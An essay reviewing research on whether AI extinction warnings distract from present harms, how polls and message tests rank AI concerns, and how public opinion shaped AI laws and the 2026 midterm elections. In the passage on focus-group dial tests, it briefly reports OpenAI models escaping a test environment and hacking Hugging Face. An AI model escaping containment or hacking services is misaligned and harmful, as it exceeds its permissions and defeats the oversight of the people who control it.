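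Critics often complain that extinction warnings draw attention away from harms AI is already doing. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people, having registered their predictions beforehand. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

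Some participants read five headlines about AI as a catastrophic danger, each with a short introduction. Others read five about present harms or five about benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ between groups in content but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely each outcome was within ten years, and how much it would matter.

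The catastrophic headlines did change minds a little. They raised ratings of AI's capability to cause catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If they also distracted people, ratings of immediate harms should have fallen. These are the changes compared with the control group:

| Rating of immediate harms | First measured | Repeated in the third experiment |
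|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the +0.18 remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. The fall of 0.42 in the second experiment, the only result that looks like distraction, narrowly missed significance after the correction and did not recur in the larger third experiment. Hoes and Gilardi reasonably conclude that there is no consistent evidence of distraction.

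That answers only part of the critics' complaint. Survey respondents can give every danger a high rating, but newspapers have limited space on the front page and parliaments have limited time. Critics who worry that extinction will take up all of a minister's attention won't learn much from ratings that don't make people choose between dangers.

Participants rated immediate harms as much more likely than catastrophe, which supports the simpler explanation for the message test. Surprisingly, they rated the two as about equally significant if they happened. They may not have taken the catastrophic outcomes literally, or both ratings may have been close to the top of the scale.

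### Rankings depend on the list

In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. Trippenbach and colleagues report that people ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. When asked about AI itself, 60% worried about its effect on relationships and 57% about its effect on jobs. Among parents, 69% worried about their child having a romantic relationship with an AI.

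The survey also sorted people into 20 groups by their attitudes, to find those that campaigners could mobilize most easily. "Tech-Positive Urbanites" use AI a lot, go to protests and fear for their own jobs. "World Guardians" feel more secure in their jobs but worry about future generations, and 60% of them think there is too little regulation. Both groups are unusually willing to act, but the same message is unlikely to suit them both.

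The survey's findings on extinction are less clear. Trippenbach and colleagues cite it as evidence that concern about losing control of AI has held steady at around 60%. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites the same foundation's research as evidence of a fall from 67% to 36% in two years. Both argue against leading with extinction, but they can't be describing the same trend.

Other pollsters get different rankings by offering different choices. Gallup (2026) lists job losses among Americans' top concerns about AI, and Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that worry about job losses is rising. But in a poll that included electricity problems among the choices, described in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 29% named higher electricity costs as their biggest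 concern and 24% named blackouts, compared with 21% for job losses.

The same problem affects the American message test, which had no environmental theme. In March 2026 the research group Social Change Lab ran a randomized trial with 3,467 British adults, who read about different AI harms and then reported how willing they were to act. On the trial's index, environmental harm scored 100, jobs 58, relationships 38 and extinction 14. These scores are relative, so 14 doesn't mean that 14% of readers would act. Extinction did badly in both countries, but jobs, the top theme in the American test, scored well below environmental harm in Britain. Over a quarter of the British participants also signed a real petition for AI regulation. This is better evidence of mobilization than a stated preference, though the overall figure doesn't show which harm led them to sign.

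In the same trial, reading about AI in warfare raised concern about extinction more than reading about extinction did. Readers can see how a war might kill everyone, whereas Nello Cristianini had found that the Statement on AI Risk didn't explain how AI would. Extinction messages may therefore raise less concern partly because they leave out this explanation.

Social Change Lab's funding proposal on Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, promised evidence that campaigners could use immediately. Andrew Ng, who founded DeepLearning.AI, objects to this kind of research in *How anti-AI propaganda hurts the public*, and expects a flood of messages built on whatever tested well. He has a point, since an argument can move people even if it is false or the harm it describes is small. In an experiment by the economist Abel Brodeur and co-authors, negative messages about AI's environmental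 effects raised support for regulating it. A campaigner who privately fears extinction could win support with such messages, but Yudkowsky and Soares consider that dishonest.

### After the warnings of September 2026

All these message tests took place before Hubinger's post. When Trippenbach and colleagues wrote, searches for "AI extinction" had stayed very low, and even the 2023 Statement on AI Risk had caused only a small peak. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until news of Adam Raine's death broke in August 2025. But in September 2026, CBS, the BBC and the Guardian all covered Hubinger's post, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). The jargon guides soon followed, and the people who read them were probably able to engage with the idea of extinction.

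Polls show less reliably how much opinion changed, because pollsters worded their questions so differently. The earliest figure here comes from a 2023 YouGov poll. SmarterArticles reports the October 2025 figure, from a survey for Yahoo News. The June 2026 figure comes from Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), and the two September figures come from The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

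| Poll published or taken | What Americans said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | At least somewhat concerned about AI ending the human race | 46% |
| October 2025 | Somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity | 53% |
| June 2026 | Likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI | 27% |
| September 16, 2026 | At least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity | About two-thirds |
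| September 30, 2026 | At least somewhat concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |

The last three rows alone are weak evidence that fear nearly tripled over the summer. The October 2025 figure was already twice the June one, and it is unlikely that half of the worried people stopped worrying in the eight months between. "Could potentially threaten" is also much easier to agree with than "likely", and the June poll surveyed registered voters rather than all adults.

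Repeated questions are safer to compare. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals between 2023 and 2026, but barely changed among conservatives (45% to 44%). So some people do respond to this danger, though a comparison over three years can't show how much of the rise came from September's warnings. Quinnipiac also repeated a question from March about whether AI will do more harm than good in people's daily lives. In September, 53% said more harm, little changed from before the warnings. That question isn't about extinction, but a panicked public would probably have answered it differently.

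Even a large rise in concern wouldn't settle which message mobilizes people, because people can be persuaded that AI is dangerous without making it a priority. In Jain's June poll, only 6% of voters put AI among their two most important issues, and 25% thought extinction likely but left AI off that list. More than nine in ten of those who thought AI was likely to wipe out humanity considered at least two other issues more important. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reported a September Politico poll in which most people accepted that AI could destroy humanity, but Jain's voters show that people can accept this without being terrified.

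When Quinnipiac offered four options for the pace of AI development, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) similarly found that Americans wanted to slow AI but not stop it. Even after a month of headlines about rogue AI, Quinnipiac found that 52% were more worried about people using AI to do harm, while 33% were more worried about AI agents acting on their own. A campaign against misuse therefore starts with a larger audience than one against rogue AI.

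Campaigners may be able to warn about present harms and extinction together. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious held focus groups with conservative and liberal men and women, who turned dials to show their reactions as they listened. According to the firm's *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), one story worked with all of them. It began with current problems such as jobs, data centers and harm to children, then described how OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, before turning to future catastrophes.

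The Hugging Face incident may have supplied some of the personal experience that Trippenbach and colleagues thought was missing. They similarly argue that *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, moved viewers because many still remembered bombed cities. Few people have been hacked by an AI, but most can imagine it, and in 2025 speakers had no such event to cite. But focus groups are too small to show that the order of the story matters. A proper test would randomly assign people to hear the whole story, only its beginning or only its end, and then count how many contacted a representative.

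## Whether public understanding changes AI law and policy

Suppose a state senator is undecided about the imaginary bill on outside testing of AI models. One constituent, an engineer, knows exactly what the testers would do and thinks the bill is a waste of time. A retired teacher supports the bill without knowing what a model is. A nurse understands and supports it, but will choose a candidate based on grocery prices. If the teacher is angry enough to choose a candidate based on AI alone, the senator has more reason to worry about the teacher than about the nurse, even though the nurse understands the bill better.

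Public influence on policy could depend on what people understand, what they want, or how much they care. Advocates of plain language mostly work on understanding and hope that the other two follow. Wiblin (2026), in *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, argues that large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia already think AI is advancing dangerously fast. The problem, in Wiblin's view, is that the issue "isn't yet extremely important to them". If that is right, even a campaign that explained AI clearly to everyone could have little effect on policy.

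### When opinion changes policy

Political scientists have studied the link between public opinion and policy for decades, mostly on subjects other than AI. *Effects of Public Opinion on Policy* (1983), by Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro, examined 357 changes in American opinion between 1935 and 1979. When policy also changed, it moved in the same direction as opinion about two-thirds of the time, compared with half the time by chance. Policy matched opinion more often when people ranked the issue as important and when opinion had moved a long way.

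Three decades later, Page reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), a study with Martin Gilens of 1,779 proposed policy changes. Once they accounted for what affluent people and organized interest groups wanted, the average citizen's preferences had almost no effect on which proposals were adopted, while business groups had considerable influence.

This famous result is easy to overstate. Other political scientists pointed out that middle-income and affluent Americans agreed on about nine in ten of the proposals, so average citizens often got what they wanted. When the two groups disagreed, the affluent won only slightly more than half the time. The finding about organized groups has held up better than the idea that the rich always win.

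Organized groups have the most influence when the public isn't paying attention. Pepper Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) describes how company managers in several countries got the corporate takeover rules they wanted because voters paid no attention. They had a harder time over executive pay, which made people angry. William Gormley argued in 1986 that issues that are both complex and obscure end up in "board room politics", where officials and the industry settle matters between themselves.

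AI was complex and obscure until recently. Plain language can make it seem less complex, but doesn't by itself make it matter more to voters than concerns such as rent. Research that compares what people told pollsters they wanted with what governments did also provides little evidence about the role of understanding, because it treats identical answers the same even when the people who gave them understood the issue differently.

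### Five million tweets and Congress

In *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, Schiff (2024) tested whether public attention to AI affects Congress. Schiff collected about 4.9 million tweets with the hashtag #AI from between January 2017 and December 2019. Members of Congress posted 1,477 tweets about AI over the same period. Schiff used keywords to find tweets that mentioned ethics (such as bias or privacy), innovation and the economy, or competition with other countries.

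It would prove nothing to show that both counts rose together, because over three years many things rise together. Schiff therefore first modeled how each count normally moved from week to week. The question was then whether Congress tweeted more than its own pattern predicted in weeks when the public was unusually busy. These are the results for a week in which public tweets were one standard deviation above normal, roughly the size of a typical fluctuation:

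| Subject of the tweets | Congress's usual number per week | Extra tweets from Congress | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI in general | 6.66 | 1.49 | 22% |
| Innovation | 2.28 | 0.46 | 20% |
| Ethics | 1.98 | 0.26 | 13% (not significant) |
| Competition | 0.81 | 0.03 | 4% (not significant) |

An extra 1.5 tweets a week is a small response from all of Congress. The percentage may also be a little high, since 1,477 tweets over three years is about 9.5 a week rather than 6.66. In the other direction, when Congress had a busy week, the public tweeted only about 2% more.

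That first analysis looks at a single week at a time, so it can't tell who spoke first. A second one uses earlier weeks to forecast the present. In simplified form, with C for Congress's tweets, P for the public's and N for *New York Times* articles about AI, it looks like this:

C this week = a + b × (C last week) + p × (P last week) + n × (N last week) + error

If p is clearly above zero, knowing how much the public tweeted about AI last week improves the forecast of how much Congress will tweet about it this week, even when the forecast already includes last week's congressional tweets and newspaper coverage. Schiff looked back two weeks instead of one and again found that the public led Congress. The public's tweets accounted for 9% to 10% of the variation in how much Congress tweeted about AI, while Congress had no such effect on the public.

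The public's tweets can predict what members of Congress tweet without causing it. In March 2018, for example, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. People could tweet about the crash within minutes, but a senator's office might take a week to agree on a statement. The public's tweets would then predict the senator's even if nobody in the office had read them, because both were reacting to the crash. Schiff admits that the models leave out such events, but thinks few outside influences would reach Congress or the public except through the media or each other. That seems optimistic, since members of Congress also hear from lobbyists, agencies and their own staff.

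Schiff reports that the public influenced Congress on AI generally and on innovation, but not on ethics. The finding on ethics is uncertain because Congress posted only about two tweets a week on the subject, so the gap between the 13% estimated for ethics and 20% could easily be due to chance. Over the three years, ethics went from almost none of Congress's AI tweets to about half, while its share of the public's AI tweets rose only from 5% or 6% to 8%. Members of Congress evidently became interested in AI ethics without waiting for the public on Twitter to do so.

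The Twitter users in Schiff's study, who added #AI to their posts, weren't a cross-section of voters. Twitter users in general were younger, more urban, more educated and more often male than other Americans. Schiff defends studying them on the grounds that such people are also more likely to vote and contact politicians. An earlier study of 100 policy topics, by Pablo Barberá and colleagues, found that the general public did not lead Congress, but that more attentive groups did to a modest extent. Schiff's tweeters seem more like an attentive group, so the two results may not conflict.

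The study would be harder to repeat now. Wiblin says that someone is funding networks of fake accounts on X (formerly Twitter) to make opposition to AI regulation look popular. Counting their posts as public opinion would overstate that opposition.

### Emails to 7,300 legislative offices

Experiments can establish cause, at least for small effects. In late 2021, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff worked with a think tank to email all of the roughly 7,300 state legislators in the United States. They randomly assigned each office to receive expert information about AI, a story, or, as a control, background on the think tank (Schiff and Schiff, 2023, *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*). One of the stories was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition.

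Expert information raised engagement by 28% over the control message, and stories raised it by 34%. Engagement meant clicking a link to a fact sheet or story, or registering for or attending a webinar about AI for state legislators. These increases are relative, so if 10 in every 100 offices had responded to the control message, a 34% increase would bring that to between 13 and 14.

The story about one man's arrest did about as well with lawmakers as expert information did, even though the subject was technical. Messages about ethics also did as well as messages about the economy, in both parties.

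But a click doesn't show how a legislator will vote. The person who clicked may have been an aide, and may have disagreed with the message. In *When “Tried and True” Advocacy Strategies Backfire*, Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2021) tested messages about childcare on state legislators and found that a story can even reduce their support for the policy it is meant to promote. Schiff and Schiff also didn't vary the amount of jargon in their emails, so their experiment didn't directly test the effect of plain wording.

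Another experiment looked more directly at lawmakers' decisions. Adam Zelizer described it to the Niskanen Center, a think tank. Zelizer met with about 75 legislators in one Southern state and briefed each of them on four real bills, picked at random from a set of 16. Zelizer could then compare how a legislator treated those bills with how they treated the others. The center introduced the findings as "an optimistic account of lawmakers". The experiment provides good evidence about legislators' understanding, but it didn't test the public's. Campaigners might reasonably choose to explain AI to legislators directly, since that would cost less than reaching several million voters.

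### Idaho's law on bail software

In 2019 Idaho became the first state to pass a law regulating AI in pretrial risk assessment. Courts use this software to estimate whether a defendant released before trial is likely to miss a court date or commit another crime. *How New Issues Become Polarized*, by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, follows the bill, HB 118, through its hearings and votes, so readers can see who changed what.

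The first draft of the bill required the software to be open to public inspection and proven free of bias. Supporters told a House committee that such tools could introduce racial bias. Representative Hartgen, a Republican opponent, denied that this bias existed. Mark Manweiler, speaking for Idaho's criminal defense lawyers, opposed the bill for a different reason. He argued that the existing bail system was plainly unfair to people without money, and that the bill would obstruct a reform over only "a theoretical potential problem".

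The sponsor, a Republican named Greg Chaney, then argued instead that the problem was that nobody could tell how much weight the software gave each factor. He told the committee that "at a minimum we need to see inside the black box". The bill passed the committee narrowly. Legislators then removed the requirement to prove that the software was unbiased but kept the public's right to inspect it, with no exception for trade secrets, and passed the bill unanimously.

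The "black box" metaphor seems to have helped. Almost anybody can see why a judge shouldn't rely on a black box, and a legislator could agree without taking a position on race. But the plainer argument accompanied a weaker law, which let Idahoans read how the software worked but didn't require anyone to show that it worked fairly.

The public's influence on the law is harder to find. Jeff Clayton, who runs the American Bail Coalition, helped draft and amend the bill and testified for it. The coalition represents companies that insure bail. They lose business when courts release people without bail, so they had a strong commercial reason to distrust software that might help judges do that. Clayton told the committee that academics could work on racial bias, but that transparency was the "most important piece" of the bill.

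The closest thing to public pressure was a lawsuit. A representative of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) told the committee that people had sued Idaho in 2017 over Medicaid decisions that an algorithm had influenced. This interested some legislators who had opposed the bill. So people harmed by an algorithm had some effect, through the lawsuit and the ACLU's testimony. Jacobson and colleagues mention no wider campaign by voters to pass the bill or keep the bias test. An organized industry wanted most of what passed, and its interests happened to overlap with the public's.

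### How AI became a partisan issue

Jacobson and colleagues use the Idaho law to help explain why Republicans and Democrats agreed about AI at first and then began to divide. They also surveyed 129 state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022. Of these, 65% thought it better to start regulating AI immediately than to wait, with no clear difference between the parties. While 96% supported managing AI carefully, that position is compatible with many different policies.

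The parties disagreed once the questions became specific. Among the legislators who responded, 67% of Democrats but 38% of Republicans chose formal government regulation. On police use of AI, 51% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans thought the risks outweighed the benefits. Only about 2% of legislators replied to the survey, so the exact figures aren't reliable, but the same pattern appears in the bills.

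In 2019 Illinois passed a law requiring employers that used AI to review video interviews to tell applicants and get their consent. Both parties supported it, and no witnesses appeared at the House committee. Two years later an amendment called for some of those employers to report the race of the people they interviewed and hired. The amendment had no means of enforcement, and a Republican supporter called it "dipping our toe in the water", but a small group of Republicans voted against it.

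In Colorado, a 2021 bill on discrimination by AI in insurance pricing set ten insurance associations against twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups, and passed on a party-line vote. A year later, a stricter bill on facial recognition won some Republican votes. It covered schools as well as the police, so it didn't look like just another policing bill. Six academics testified in favor, and the companies that sold the technology had few allies. Jacobson and colleagues think all of this helped, but they can't tell from four cases which factor mattered most.

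They call one of the tactics "subsystem shopping", which means presenting a bill as part of whichever policy area will give it the least trouble. They also suggest that "lack of specificity may be a strategy" for getting a first law passed. Leaving remedies out of the Statement on AI Risk was a similar choice. These tactics are a problem for people who want clear public explanations, because explaining who gains and who loses under a bill may split its supporters. But a vague bill can leave disagreements unresolved. Some Illinois legislators had agreed in 2019 only because the bill required so little, and the disagreement came back in 2021.

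All four laws passed, so the study can't show how partisanship stops a bill. The period it covers also ended before ChatGPT brought AI to ordinary voters' attention.

### The polls before the midterms

By October 2026 most Americans told pollsters that AI was a danger, but few considered it the most important issue. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) collects the figures. When the *New York Times* and Siena asked voters to name the issue that mattered most to their vote, fewer than 0.5% named AI or data centers, the large buildings full of computers that AI runs on. The economy was the most common answer, at 22%. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 3% chose AI as the country's most important problem.

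AI looks far more important in a third poll, an October Pew Research Center survey cited in *Who Pays for AI After the U.S. Midterm Elections?* (Zhou, 2026). In that survey, 84% of registered voters counted the economy as a top consideration and 44% counted AI. Voters must have been able to name more than one issue, since the figures add up to more than 100%. Nearly half of registered voters apparently consider AI when voting, although hardly anyone ranks it as their most important issue.

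Hashim and colleagues note that gun safety and abortion have never been among most voters' top five issues, yet voters who care only about one of them have swung elections. Campaigns seem to have thought AI could matter in a similar way. Technology and AI ranked sixth among subjects in Democrats' advertising spending, ahead of crime. One advertisement in Montana showed Paul Christiano, a safety researcher, warning that AI might cause human extinction. Republicans also campaigned on the issue, and a group that backs President Trump attacked Democrats for their ties to data centers.

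### What the November elections changed

On November 3, 2026, the Democrats won both houses of Congress. The next morning, Hashim (2026) wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI had decided few votes outside certain local races and ballot measures, but that strong AI legislation had become much more likely. In *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, Chow (2026) attributes more influence to AI and reports that opposition to data centers helped shape key races.

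Some election results fit Chow's account. Gina Hinojosa beat the governor of Texas after promising an immediate halt to new data centers, and in Ohio Sherrod Brown beat a senator he had called "the face of data centers", according to Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026). But Democrats also won in Kansas and South Carolina, in a year when voters were angry about prices, corruption and the conflict with Iran. Candidates who opposed data centers might have won in that landslide without mentioning them.

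The ballot measures are better evidence, because voters were deciding one question at a time and making policy directly. Merchant (2026), in *A generative election*, counts 41 measures on data centers, and voters sided against the data centers in all but one. Edgewater, Florida, wrote a data center ban into its city charter.

People can decide whether they want a data center nearby, or worry about electricity prices, without knowing much about AI or having heard of alignment. Their decisions may still affect how fast AI develops. Hashim reports that Goldman Sachs warned short-term bans could affect about 45% of the planned growth in American data center capacity. Concern about electricity prices may therefore slow AI development sooner than fear of extinction does. But the effect could be small, since companies can build in other states or countries.

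Voters have less direct influence over federal legislation. Hashim, a journalist, expects Congress to pass a bill early in 2027 that is stronger than the FRONTIER Act, which is already before the House. The new bill might require testing and government approval for the most powerful models. This forecast depends partly on how many Senate seats the Democrats hold. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so if the Democrats hold 56 seats, as Hashim thought they might, they would need four Republican votes.

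Trump could also veto any bill, as Revell (2026) points out in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house. Even on Hashim's highest estimates of 56 senators and 261 representatives, the Democrats would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and 29 in the House. Hashim thinks that Trump, because he hates losing, might sign a bill that would have been unthinkable a year earlier.

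The election changed which legislators will choose between the FRONTIER Act and something stronger, but voters didn't make that choice themselves. They mostly voted on the economy. Public concern about AI may have given those legislators a reason to act, but it gave them little guidance on what the law should say.

Public concern about a technology has failed to produce laws before. Americans argued about social media for years after the 2016 election, but Congress never passed any meaningful regulation, according to Newsroom America's summary of a column by the journalist Casey Newton. Judges and juries did most of the regulating instead. Few people needed technical terms explained to understand what was wrong with social media, so a lack of plain language can't be the main reason Congress didn't act.

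Organized interests succeeded less reliably in November than Gilens and Page might lead one to expect. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) describes a fund that began with more than $100 million from investors and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to discourage AI regulation. By mid-October it had reported a quarter with no new donations, and it later lost the only competitive race it had entered in South Carolina. This fits Culpepper's idea that business does worse when people are paying attention. But the winning side had organized money too. Political funds supporting stricter AI safety rules had become a major force by then, and members of Congress may be responding to them as much as to the public.

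### Concern is easier to measure than understanding

None of this research tested what the public understood about AI and then checked whether that understanding affected a law. Schiff counted tweets equally, regardless of how much the people who wrote them knew about AI.

In June 2023, interviewers in Germany telephoned 1,506 people and asked how well informed they felt about AI, whether they had looked for information about it, whether they had heard of the European Union's planned AI law, and whether there should be legal requirements for AI. In *Understanding support for AI regulation*, Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025) examined which answers helped predict others. People who had looked for information were more likely to have heard of the law. Whether they wanted legal requirements depended much more on their politics and on whether they thought the EU's rules were strict enough.

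So knowing that a law exists and wanting one seem to have different causes. But the survey didn't test anyone's knowledge, and people who feel well informed may not be. Cremaschi and colleagues also assumed that politics could influence opinions about AI but not the reverse, so they couldn't have found that worry about AI changes how people vote.

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) used a 2023 US survey to see who supported slowing AI down or banning its most advanced forms. Support was higher among people who saw more risk in AI and among those who trusted the government, and lower among those who trusted AI companies. Perceived risk doesn't measure understanding, since someone can fear AI after years of study or because they think a chatbot is alive.

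People may also get their opinions from the politicians they are supposed to be influencing. Broockman and Butler studied this in *How Do Citizens React When Politicians Support Policies They Oppose?* State legislators sent letters to some of their constituents, taking the opposite side from them on an issue. Some letters explained the legislator's reasons at length and others gave almost none, but even those with little justification moved constituents toward the legislator's view. So when voters agree with a senator about an AI bill, they may have taken their view from the senator, perhaps without learning much about the bill.
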